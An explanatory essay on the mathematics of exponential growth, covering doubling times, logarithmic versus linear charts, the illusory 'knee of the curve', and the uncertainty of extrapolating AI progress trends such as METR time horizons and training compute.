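# Why exponential growth curves look vertical, and what they tell us about the pace of AI progress

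## Doubling times and the two ways of drawing growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it always takes the same length of time to double, however large it gets. That length of time is called its doubling time. Money in an account with a fixed interest rate grows this way, and so do bacteria in a dish while their food lasts. People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) regularly talk about doubling times because several of the field's standard measures have doubled many times within a few years. Graphs of these measures often seem to shoot off the top of the page, and readers draw conclusions about the future from that shape. How well the shape supports those conclusions depends on simple arithmetic that is easy to get wrong.

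Suppose a quantity stands at x₀ today and doubles every T months. After t months it stands at

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

The exponent t/T is the number of doublings. Three doubling times multiply the quantity by 8. Half a doubling time multiplies it by the square root of 2, which is about 1.41, rather than 1.5.

Mathematicians more often write the same curve as x(t) = x₀ · e^(kt), where e is the constant 2.718… and k is the growth rate: the quantity's increase per unit of time, divided by its size at that moment. The derivation in Ximera, an online mathematics text from Ohio State University, links the two forms by asking when the quantity will be twice what it is now. The condition is x₀ · e^(k(t+T)) = 2 · x₀ · e^(kt). Dividing both sides by x₀ · e^(kt) leaves e^(kT) = 2, and so

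T = ln 2 / k ≈ 0.693 / k

The doubling time doesn't depend on the starting amount or the date. A corner shop and a multinational that grow at the same constant rate have the same doubling time, and it stays the same from year to year.

### From doubling times to yearly factors

Some writers express growth as a doubling time, others as a factor per year, and others as a percentage. If the doubling time is T months, the factor per year is 2^(12/T).

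| Doubling time | Factor per year | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 100% | 40 months |
| 9 months | about 2.5 | 152% | 30 months |
| 7 months | about 3.3 | 228% | 23 months |
| 4 months | 8 | 700% | 13 months |
| 3.6 months | about 10 | 908% | 12 months |

The percentage is always 100 points lower than the factor would suggest, so a quantity that triples has grown by 200%, not 300%. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) say the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every seven months. They convert this to growth of over 200% a year, or more than a tripling, and to a factor of over 1,000 within six years. The arithmetic is correct, since six years contain a little over ten doublings and ten doublings make 1,024.

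Short doubling times need more care than long ones because the same change has a larger effect. Cutting a nine-month doubling time by one month raises the yearly growth factor from 2.5 to 2.8, while cutting a four-month doubling time by one month raises it from 8 to 16. Even rounding can matter over several years. *Time Horizon 1.1*, by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, gives one doubling time as 196 days and adds "7 months" in brackets, but 196 days is closer to six and a half months. Using seven months instead of 196 days lowers the growth factor from 3.6 to 3.3 over one year, and from roughly 2,300 to 1,250 over six years.

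### Growth that is not exponential

In everyday speech, "exponential" often just means fast. In the technical sense, a quantity grows exponentially if it increases by a constant percentage in each period, even if that percentage is small. At 1% a year, it takes about 70 years to double.

Linear growth adds equal amounts in equal times. World population has grown linearly for at least half a century, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The World’s Population Hasn’t Grown Exponentially for at Least Half a Century*, although people often cite it as the model of exponential growth. A linear quantity still doubles, but each doubling takes longer than the last. A firm that sells $1,000 of goods in its first year and increases its annual sales by $1,000 every year needs one year to reach $2,000, two more to reach $4,000 and four more to reach $8,000.

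Power-law growth is easier to mistake for exponential growth. The quantity is proportional to a fixed power of the time elapsed, such as t² or t³, so it adds more each year than the year before and its curve bends upward. But its doubling time lengthens. A quantity that grows as t² doubles each time t grows by a factor of √2, so the next doubling takes about four years at year 10 and about eight at year 20. A higher power shortens the doubling time, but for any power it stays proportional to the time already elapsed. Every growing exponential therefore eventually overtakes every power law, though this may take a long time.

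A curve that bends upward can have a doubling time that is lengthening, constant or shrinking. These cases are hard to tell apart by eye on an ordinary graph.

### The same numbers on two axes

An ordinary graph has a linear vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal amounts. MathBench's *Why does log-transformation unbend the plot of exponential growth?*, a teaching page from the University of Maryland, uses tick marks at 0, 5, 10 and 15 as an example. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal factors, so evenly spaced marks might be 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, or 1, 2, 4 and 8. A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, because repeatedly halving a positive number never reaches zero.

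Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of a start-up that sells $1,000 of goods in its first year and doubles its sales every year for twelve years. We can plot these sales on two sheets of paper. On the first, each centimetre of height represents $100,000. On the second, the bottom edge represents $1,000 and every two centimetres of height represent a doubling.

| Year | Sales | Height on the linear axis | Height on the logarithmic axis |
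|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 0.01 cm | 0 cm |
| 4 | $8,000 | 0.08 cm | 6 cm |
| 7 | $64,000 | 0.64 cm | 12 cm |
| 10 | $512,000 | 5.12 cm | 18 cm |
| 11 | $1,024,000 | 10.24 cm | 20 cm |
| 12 | $2,048,000 | 20.48 cm | 22 cm |

On the linear sheet, the points for the first seven years all lie within seven millimetres of the bottom edge, and the twelfth year alone adds more than ten centimetres. On the logarithmic sheet, every year adds two centimetres, so the points lie on a straight line.

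The reason is that logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Each doubling multiplies the sales by 2, which adds log 2 to their logarithm, and the height on the second sheet is just that logarithm in centimetres. If doublings come at equal intervals, the curve climbs by equal steps at equal intervals, which is what a straight line does. Taking the logarithm of both sides of the growth formula gives the line's equation:

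log x(t) = log x₀ + (log 2 / T) · t

The slope is log 2 / T, where T is the doubling time, so a shorter doubling time makes a steeper line. The line bends upward if the doubling time shrinks along the way and downward if it lengthens. On the logarithmic sheet, the curve for the firm that adds $1,000 a year would rise two centimetres between the first and second years, but only a quarter of a centimetre between the eleventh and twelfth. If sales grew as the square of the year, the curve would also flatten, rising four centimetres in the first interval and half a centimetre in the last.

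Analysts use the slope to measure doubling times. *Exponential growth*, a guide from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, does this with the case counts of an epidemic. Reading the table by eye suggests that cases double about every three days. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the same counts has a slope of 0.251 per day, and dividing 0.693 by 0.251 gives a doubling time of 2.76 days. The fitted estimate uses every data point rather than the few compared by eye.

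The linear sheet suits someone who has to supply the start-up's warehouse, because it shows amounts in proportion. In the twelfth year, sales rise by as much as the company sold in the whole of the eleventh. The logarithmic sheet is better for judging pace but misleading about size, because it gives the step from $1,000 to $2,000 the same two centimetres as the step from $1 million to $2 million. On both sheets, the apparent steepness also depends on the scale. At four centimetres per doubling, the straight line would be twice as steep with the same doubling time, so comparing slopes by eye is safe only within a single graph.

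### The AI quantities that double

Four measures come up again and again in the debate over AI's pace, and they differ in what a doubling of each would mean.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Because it is a count, doubling it has a clear meaning. According to O'Neill and colleagues, the training compute of the most advanced models of their day doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, or grew by a factor of four to five a year. Training compute measures what developers put into a model, not how much the model improves.

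The total computing power of AI chips sold is also an input, but for the whole industry. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates it from the sales of the largest chip designers, which its *AI chip sales* lists as Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Because the chips differ in power, Epoch AI often expresses the total as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. Some figures cover only the chips sold in a given period, while others cover all the chips accumulated so far. In 2025 the accumulated total tripled, while the computing power newly installed that year was 2.7 times that of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. With a constant doubling time, both would grow at the same rate. When growth slows, the growth rate of the accumulated total takes longer to fall. If sales grew about 2.5-fold every year, the pace Epoch AI reports since 2024, the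 last two years of sales would make up about 84% of all the computing power ever sold.

A model's time horizon, METR's measure of what it can do, is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR estimates it from the model's results on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, for which it has timed people or otherwise assigned a human duration. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though the name misleads many readers into thinking the model works unattended for two hours. The model typically finishes several times faster than the human would.

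The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI derives from a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Its zero point is a convention, like the zero of the Celsius scale, so a model that scores 150 is not twice as capable as one that scores 75. The ECI therefore has no useful doubling time, but we can use it to check whether models gain more points per year than they used to.

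The difficulty goes beyond the ECI. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (the y is the vertical axis of a graph) argues that benchmark scores may only rank models. A higher score is evidence that one model is better than another, but it may not show by how much, or by what factor. O'Neill and colleagues overlook this problem when they go from task lengths that more than triple each year to AI systems that become "over three times more capable each year". Task length can triple because it has a natural zero and a natural unit, but it is a further claim that capability triples with it. They rightly caution that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks.

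### What is in dispute

O'Neill and colleagues worry that people expect change to follow a straight line and will therefore underestimate how fast AI arrives. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, worries instead that extrapolations of charts like METR's greatly overstate the length of task AI can handle in real research, judging by data from inside OpenAI and Google. Their disagreement involves two questions that are easy to confuse: what we can infer about the pace of AI progress from a steep curve on an ordinary graph, and what we can infer from a shrinking doubling time.

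Even careful advice can blur the difference between linear and logarithmic charts. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, Fox recommends watching the slope of METR's curve more than its latest point. This is good advice on a logarithmic axis, where the slope is the growth rate. On a linear axis, the slope of an exponential rises every month even though its doubling time stays the same. In Fox's own example, the time horizon seems to start on a faster trend at some point in 2024, and the break is easier to see on the logarithmic version of the chart.

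The size of such a break greatly affects forecasts. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have since grown about tenfold a year, which shortens the doubling time from about 7.5 months to 3.6. If a model has a time horizon of one hour, three years of growth at the older pace would bring its successors to about 27 hours, a little over three working days, while the newer pace would bring them to about 1,000 hours, or half a working year.

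## Why a constant doubling time looks vertical on an ordinary graph

On an ordinary graph, time horizons that grow tenfold a year and time horizons that grow threefold a year both end in a near-vertical climb. Three years of the faster series and about six and a quarter years of the slower one each cover ten doublings, so their curves match when plotted in frames of the same shape. A reader has to check the dates along the bottom to see which one grows faster. The shape depends only on how many doublings the graph covers, and whoever draws the graph chooses that number, often without thinking about it.

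### The same picture with new labels

Waiting s months multiplies an exponential by a fixed factor:

2^((t+s)/T) = 2^(s/T) · 2^(t/T)

The factor 2^(s/T) doesn't contain t, so it is the same at every point of the curve. Shifting an exponential in time therefore has the same effect as stretching it vertically. Rescaling the vertical axis removes the stretch, and most plotting programs do this automatically when they fit the axis to the largest value.

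An invented series starts at 1 and doubles every six months. In year 5, an analyst plots it on a graph ten centimetres square, with a vertical axis running from zero to the latest value. In year 10, a second analyst plots the most recent five years the same way.

| Time before the drawing | Value in the year-5 chart | Value in the year-10 chart | Height in both charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 | 1,024 | 0.01 cm |
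| 4 years | 4 | 4,096 | 0.04 cm |
| 3 years | 16 | 16,384 | 0.16 cm |
| 2 years | 64 | 65,536 | 0.63 cm |
| 1 year | 256 | 262,144 | 2.5 cm |
| None | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 10 cm |

The second chart is a copy of the first with every number on the vertical axis multiplied by 1,024. In each, three quarters of the growth happens in the final year. If the second analyst plots all ten years, the curve from the first chart takes up the left half of the new one, and its steep final rise is now only a tenth of a millimetre high.

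Kevin Kelly's essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium, first posted in 2006) describes a set of charts in which Philip Winston extends one curve by ten years at a time. With each extension, the point that had been at the top of a near-vertical climb ends up on the flat part of the curve. Kelly concludes that an exponential seems to shoot upward at whatever date the chart ends. He is right, but he also calls the slope there infinite, when it is finite and we can calculate it.

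### How steep the right-hand edge gets

Suppose a square frame covers N doublings from left to right, and its vertical axis again runs from zero to the latest value. We measure height and width as fractions of the frame. At a point n doublings before the right-hand edge, the curve's height is 2^(-n), because each doubling we go back halves it. An exponential climbs at a rate of ln 2, or about 0.693, times its current height per doubling time. N doubling times fit into the width of the frame, so

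slope = N · ln 2 · 2^(-n)

At the right-hand edge, n is zero and the slope is 0.693 · N, where a slope of 1 is an angle of 45°. The slope halves with every doubling we go back from that edge, so the curve flattens quickly.

| Doublings in the frame | Slope at the right edge | Angle at the right edge | Slope passes 45° | Sharpest bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 74° | 1.8 doublings before the edge | 2.3 doublings before the edge |
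| 10 | 6.9 | 82° | 2.8 doublings before the edge | 3.3 doublings before the edge |
| 20 | 13.9 | 86° | 3.8 doublings before the edge | 4.3 doublings before the edge |

The fourth column comes from setting the slope to 1, which gives n = log₂(N · ln 2). The last column uses the point where the curve bends most sharply. If s is the slope, the curvature of an exponential is proportional to s / (1 + s²)^(3/2), which is largest when s = 1/√2, an angle of about 35°. The slope doubles with each doubling of the curve, so it takes half a doubling to grow from 1/√2 to 1. The sharpest bend therefore always comes half a doubling before the curve passes 45°.

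After ten doublings, the end of the curve is within eight degrees of vertical. The series in the example reaches that angle in five years, and a quantity that grows at 1% a year reaches it in about 700 years. So the angle doesn't show how fast something is growing unless we also know how much time the chart covers.

The chart's shape also affects how steep the curve looks. A widescreen slide is 16 units wide for every 9 units of height, so it reduces every slope to 9/16 of its value on a square chart. On the ten-doubling chart, the curve's angle at the right edge drops from 82° to 76°, and the point where the curve passes 45° moves right by 0.8 of a doubling. In the invented series, an analyst who dated the start of the steep part by eye would therefore date it five months later on the slide than on the square chart.

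### The "knee of the curve"

Many people see a bend in such a chart and think it marks an event. The best-known example is *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), in which the inventor and futurist describes the Singularity, a future period of technological change so rapid that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil wrote that the capacity of information technology and the rate at which new technical approaches replace old ones were both beginning to reach the "knee of the curve". He defined this as "the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable", after which growth soon becomes explosive.

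The book marks the knee on a graph with a linear vertical axis. Technology capability runs from 0 to 160 and time from 0 to 10, with no units on either. If Kurzweil had extended the curve at the same time scale and ended the vertical axis at 1,600, the bend would have appeared 3.3 doublings later.

*The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) makes this objection with four graphs of the same exponential function on different vertical scales. The knee seems to lie at about time 70 on the first graph, but moves back to about time 7 as the scale is expanded. A later chapter, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), adds a simpler demonstration that an exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, with no knee.

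Amit Patel had raised the same problem when the book came out, in the blog post *singularity is near* (2005). The post quotes the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, who observed that on almost any issue the knee seems to lie in the recent past. If you plot the curve again five years later, he said, the knee will have moved forward five years. The invented series behaves the same way. The sharpest bend lies 20 months before the drawing both in the year-5 chart and in the year-10 chart of the last five years, but its value is about 104 in the first and about 107,000 in the second. If the second analyst plots all ten years, the bend lies 26 months before the drawing, at about 53,500. These numbers add nothing to what we already knew about the series from its doubling time.

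An exponential curve has no special date, but it does have a built-in time scale, its doubling time, which we can measure on a chart with a marked time axis. Patel called exponentials "scale-free", and a commenter, Keith Duggar, correctly objected. The term fits a function like 1/t, which keeps its shape if we stretch time by any factor.

Some of Kurzweil's defenders mean something else by the knee. Another commenter on Patel's post suggested that it is when a technology begins to affect most people's daily lives, which for the internet came some time between the first magazine covers about the "information superhighway" and the year 2000. Modis also considers this reading and warns that it is subjective. The event is real, but it depends on what people do with the technology, and we can't find its date by looking for a bend in the curve.

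Modis's own attempt to place such a knee illustrates the difficulty. He puts the knee for world population around 1950, at 2.5 billion people, but notes that some historians date the start of the population explosion to the mid-17th century, at around 700 million. He nevertheless uses knees to estimate how much growth remains before a quantity levels off. With his ceiling of 9 billion people, the population would grow by a factor of 3.6 after the later knee and almost 13 after the earlier one. Because the estimate depends so heavily on where the observer sees a knee, it doesn't tell us much about the ceiling.

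Kurzweil also predicted that before the middle of this century growth would be so steep as to look "essentially vertical". His earlier essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) describes the Singularity as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth". But an exponential doesn't have phases. It looks nearly vertical at the end of any chart that covers enough doublings, including charts drawn in 1905 or 2005. Kurzweil separately argues that the doubling time of computing power has shrunk. If so, that would be a real change of pace, but the evidence would have to come from measured doubling times, not from the knee in the curve.

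### Vertical ahead, flat behind

In June 2025, twenty years after Kurzweil's book, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the curve without a knee. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", although it is "one smooth curve". He expected living through it to feel "impressive but manageable".

We can check the first remark with algebra. Suppose the quantity is x today, and we compare its values D doublings earlier and D doublings later.

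Gain behind us = x · (1 − 2^(-D))

Gain ahead of us = x · (2^D − 1)

Growth over the next D doublings is exactly 2^D times growth over the previous D. In year 5 of the invented series, the previous five years have added 1,023 and the next five will add 1,047,552. On a graph of all ten years, the first five look like a flat line along the bottom. The same is true of the five years on either side of year 50, so Altman's "always" is correct as long as the graph covers several doublings in each direction.

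Over a short stretch, the contrast almost vanishes. If a quantity doubles every six months, each month's gain is only 12% larger than the previous month's. Kurzweil also notes that an exponential looks like a straight line over a brief period, which he thinks is why people tend to extend the current pace into the future. The similarity between neighbouring months lends some support to Altman's second remark, but how manageable the changes feel will also depend on their size, which the 12% figure doesn't measure.

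Whether recent growth looks vertical or flat depends on where the chart ends. The charts people usually see stop at today, so the latest doublings fill most of the height and the recent past looks vertical. Altman describes the recent past as flat because he has in mind a chart that includes the future, where much higher values push today's value towards the bottom. The same two years of data can look steep in a company's slides and flat in a forecast of the next decade.

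The essay's opening claim that "the takeoff has started" fits less well with a smooth curve. Altman went further on a podcast in July 2026, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", a remark that Riemer and Peter (2026) dispute in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. A steady exponential has no takeoff, for the same reason that it has no knee. The essay does give reasons to expect a change of pace. Altman argues that AI tools already help researchers build better AI, and that robots may one day build more robots. If these loops shorten doubling times, something will indeed have started, and the curve will bend upward on a logarithmic axis.

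### Why most of the total is always recent

The start-up in the previous section, whose sales double every year, sells $2,048,000 of goods in its twelfth year. In the first eleven years together it sells $2,047,000. The latest period of any such series exceeds all the earlier ones combined, because

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n-1) = 2^n − 1

A quantity with a constant doubling time gains as much during each doubling as it held at the start of that doubling, which is more than all its earlier gains combined.

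The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made this property famous in 1963. According to Price, in *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, the later, enlarged edition of that year's book, 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive at the time. It sounds like a fact about a remarkable moment in history, but it follows from a doubling time and a lifespan. Suppose the number of people who enter science each year doubles every T years, and each of them lives for another L years. Everyone who entered more than L years ago is dead, and the total back then was smaller by a factor of 2^(L/T). So the share still alive is

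1 − 2^(-L/T)

With a doubling time of 15 years and 45 years of remaining life, the dead make up 12.5% of the total and the living 87.5%. The lower end of Price's range requires about 35 years of remaining life, and the upper end about 50.

The formula doesn't depend on the date. Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth* recounts Price's finding that the number of scientific journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early 18th century. If the number of scientists grew at a similar pace, someone in 1800 could have made nearly the same claim as Price, adjusted slightly for shorter lives.

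We can still make this claim today. Gastfriend, in *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, counted the doctorates granted in five countries since 1900, and assumed that scientists receive their doctorates at 27 and die at 80. He found that 90% of the scientists in his count were still alive, and that the doubling time since 1961 was about 18 years, up from Price's 15. With an 18-year doubling time and 53 years between doctorate and death, the formula gives 87%. His count is rough, since he extrapolated the early figures for most countries and left out everyone before 1900, but the share isn't very sensitive to such errors.

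If the yearly number of new scientists stopped rising, the share of all scientists in history who are still alive would fall from 87.5% to about 68% over the next 45 years. *The Big Crunch* (Goodstein, 1994) argued that the exponential expansion of science had ended about 25 years earlier. According to Gastfriend's figures, American doctorates began to level off in 1971, but growth in China later made up for this worldwide. A high share of living scientists is thus decent evidence that science kept growing until recently, but it isn't evidence that the present is a turning point.

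### Where the steepness is real

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, his May 2006 reply to Kelly's essay, Kurzweil concedes most of the mathematics. He agrees that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and then asks what the numbers count. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes in three years, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million nodes, also in three years. The two curves look identical, but the first period added 70,000 nodes, while the second added 70 million and did far more to change the world.

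This is a good reply. The redrawn charts show that the position of the bend is arbitrary, but they don't show that the growth in yearly gains is an illusion. The invented series gains 768 in its fifth year and 786,432 in its tenth. Relabeling the axis makes the two years look alike on the chart, but whoever has to build, power or pay for the quantity still faces a yearly increase 1,024 times as large.

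Absolute amounts matter most when something outside the series has a fixed size. In his book, Kurzweil describes a lake owner who goes on holiday while lily pads cover less than 1% of the water. The pads double every few days, and seven doublings later they have covered the lake and killed the fish. The critical date depends on the size of the lake, so it can't be read from a graph of the lily pads alone. The same pads would have needed just one more doubling to cover a lake twice as large.

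Price reasoned the same way about science. Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes* reproduces a passage in which he warned that another hundredfold increase would mean two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. He concluded that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away. A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, which at 10 to 15 years each is 66 to 100 years, so the date roughly follows from his own figures. Exponential growth must have ended by then, and Price expected the growth of science to level off.

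Calculating such a date requires a present value, a doubling time and a threshold. The quantity reaches the threshold after log₂(threshold / present value) doublings. Two people who disagree about the threshold by a factor of 8 will disagree about the date by three doubling times, which is eighteen months for the invented series and 45 years for Price's scientists. Using a threshold is a sounder way to argue about when growth will become "transformative", in Kurzweil's word, because each side must name the level that matters and explain why.

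A steady exponential never reaches infinity. Kurzweil says this in all three texts, and in his reply he explains that the Singularity is a metaphor drawn from the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see. Ed Felten, a computer scientist, shows in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that a quantity can become infinite at a definite date only if its doubling time shrinks towards zero, whereas exponential growth has a constant doubling time. The curve never becomes vertical on a chart either. For it to reach 89° at the right-hand edge of a square chart, we would have to plot about 83 doublings. The invented series would take more than 41 years to get there, and by then it would stand at almost 8 septillion (an 8 followed by 24 zeros) and would still take six months to double.

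## What a good exponential fit can and cannot show

The invented series in the previous section doubles every six months because we defined it that way. For a real quantity, analysts must estimate the doubling time from a limited number of noisy measurements. To forecast, they must also assume that it will stay the same. Good measurements can make the estimate precise and still provide almost no information about whether that assumption holds.

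### A straight line through the logarithms

METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of its time horizons, just as the Oxford guide in the first section did with epidemic case counts. If d is a model's release date in months and h is its horizon, the task is to find the numbers a and b in

log₂ h = a + b · d

The usual method, least squares, chooses a and b to minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. If the line passes at twice a model's measured horizon, that distance is one unit, whether the measured horizon is four minutes or four hours. The doubling time is 1/b months.

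### How errors compound

Suppose we estimate that a quantity doubles every four months, give or take 20%, so the true doubling time could be anywhere from 3.2 to 4.8 months. In two years the quantity would double between 5 and 7.5 times, which means it would grow 32-fold to 181-fold, with 64-fold as the central estimate. In four years it would grow about 1,000-fold to 33,000-fold.

An error in the doubling time affects forecasts of dates less than forecasts of levels. Growing 64-fold takes six doublings, which is 19 months at the faster pace and 29 at the slower one. The error in the time needed stays at 20% however long the forecast, while the error in the level compounds with every doubling.

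For models since 2023, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Over two years, that range corresponds to between 23-fold and 113-fold growth. The starting date matters even more. A line fitted to METR's data from 2019 onwards has a doubling time of 196 days, which gives 13-fold growth over two years, while a line fitted from 2024 onwards has a doubling time of 89 days, which gives 302-fold growth. The confidence interval doesn't include the uncertainty from this choice, because METR calculates it for a given starting date.

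Errors in the horizons do less harm if they affect all models alike. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 shifts the whole line up on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. With a four-month doubling time, that shift would move every forecast date by about five months.

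An error that grows or shrinks along the series does change the slope. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have hired more skilled people to time the harder tasks, though he couldn't test this. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% while those of earlier models fell by less, which made the line less steep.

### Forecast errors in other technologies

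A least-squares line treats each measurement as a separate scatter around a fixed trend. In technology, however, gains usually last. If a factory finds a cheaper process, next year's costs start from the lower level. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, therefore describe the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

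Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock carries over into all later years. To forecast τ years ahead, they start from the latest cost and extend the average yearly change of the past m years. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error, in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term inside the brackets comes from future shocks and would remain even if we knew the drift perfectly. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift, the same compounding error as with the uncertain doubling time. It exceeds the τ term once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back. The fraction in front accounts for estimating K from the same short record.

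| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 years of data | Typical error with 16 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 K | 1.1 K |
| 5 | 4.5 K | 2.8 K |
| 10 | 7.7 K | 4.3 K |
| 20 | 14.1 K | 7.2 K |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to Japanese beer. From each past year, they forecast later costs using the previous five yearly changes, then compared the forecasts with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. To match them, Farmer and Lafond had to assume that shocks are correlated from year to year, so that a good year tends to follow a good year. They found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years. Beyond that, real progress was slightly slower than forecast.

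Their forecast for solar modules shows how much the runs matter. Prices had fallen by about 10% a year for 33 years, and extending that trend to 2030 gives a fall of more than 80% from the 2013 level. They still put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. With independent shocks, the same calculation gives about 1%.

These results are good evidence that exponential trends in technology tend to continue for years, but the sample favours that conclusion. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity. They chose which to drop using the full record, which a forecaster halfway through it would not have had.

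Current AI trends are also faster than any in the set of technologies tested. Technologies that improved faster tended to have larger shocks. DNA sequencing, the fastest, halved in cost about every ten months and had the largest shocks. If we nevertheless apply the formula to seven years of time-horizon data, the typical error of a seven-year forecast is 2.3 times that of a two-year forecast on a logarithmic scale. If the two-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 3, the seven-year forecast will typically be off by a factor of 13.

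A second forecasting method isn't necessarily an independent check. Wright's law predicts costs from cumulative production instead of from the date. Its errors usually go in the same direction as those of a plain exponential trend and are of similar size, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017).

### Why an early S-curve passes for an exponential

A random walk with drift has no ceiling. If a quantity does have a ceiling L, the simplest model is the logistic curve, whose growth rate at size x is

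k(1 − x/L)

When x is tiny, this is almost exactly k, the growth rate of a pure exponential. The table shows what happens later if the initial doubling time is four months.

| Share of the ceiling | Growth rate compared with the start | Doubling time at that growth rate | Time left to the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 4.04 months | 27 months |
| 5% | 95% | 4.2 months | 17 months |
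| 10% | 90% | 4.4 months | 13 months |
| 25% | 75% | 5.3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 50% | 8 months | 0 |

At 5% of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 5% lower than at the start, though the inflection point is less than a year and a half away. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 3.5 to 5.3 months, which is far too wide to show such a small change.

A close fit to a straight line doesn't rule out an S-curve either. R², a common measure of fit, is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, so a perfect fit scores 1. Suppose we measure a logistic curve without any noise, once every initial doubling time, and the last of eleven measurements falls exactly on the inflection point. By then the proportional growth rate has halved, yet a straight line through the logarithms still has an R² of 0.996. If we extend that line by four more doubling times, it reaches 8.5 times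 the curve's ceiling.

An S-curve fitted to early data is a poor guide to where growth will level off. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so three exact measurements would determine it, but real measurements contain noise, and at low values of x the noise swamps the slight slowdown that depends on the ceiling L. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) reports that early data contain a lot of information about the initial growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the inflection point.

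Stuart Armstrong, a co-author, came to think that noise was a smaller problem than the choice of formula. His *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out that a real process need not follow the logistic formula, whose factor (1 − x/L) describes only one of many ways growth can slow. In an epidemic, the slowdown depends on who meets whom and on how people change their behaviour. Sandberg and colleagues give an S-curve that is exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling, then begins to slow. Below that point, even infinitely many perfect measurements could not distinguish a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 5. If we fit a logistic curve anyway, we get a definite ceiling, but it comes from our choice of formula.

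Early estimates of a logistic curve's ceiling also tend to be too low. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as new cases came in. Until the real inflection point arrived, the estimated one stayed close to the date of the forecast and moved forward with it. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so early estimates tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating such an estimate as a lower limit, unless there is reason to think that growth will meet resistance early.

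Forecasts of "peak oil" went wrong because knowing that oil is finite didn't tell forecasters when production would peak. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Many later forecasters announced an imminent world peak while production kept rising. In July 2020, a paper on COVID-19 predicted a peak in late October and about 14 million total infections. By September 2021, the count was at least ten times as high.

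Knowledge of the underlying process can help where curve fitting fails. An epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, so its curve must level off at or below the size of the population. For AI, the comparable evidence would come from physical and financial limits on chips, power and data.

### A sigmoid fitted to AI time horizons

METR avoids logistic curves partly because such fits are unstable, and says it has seen no sign that growth in time horizons is slowing. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It places the inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's date. Given the bias that Sandberg and colleagues describe, an inflection point near the present is weak evidence of a slowdown.

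The date also implies a ceiling of between three and four hours, because a logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. METR originally estimated 94 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, from July, so the fitted curve must have been at roughly 100 minutes in early June.

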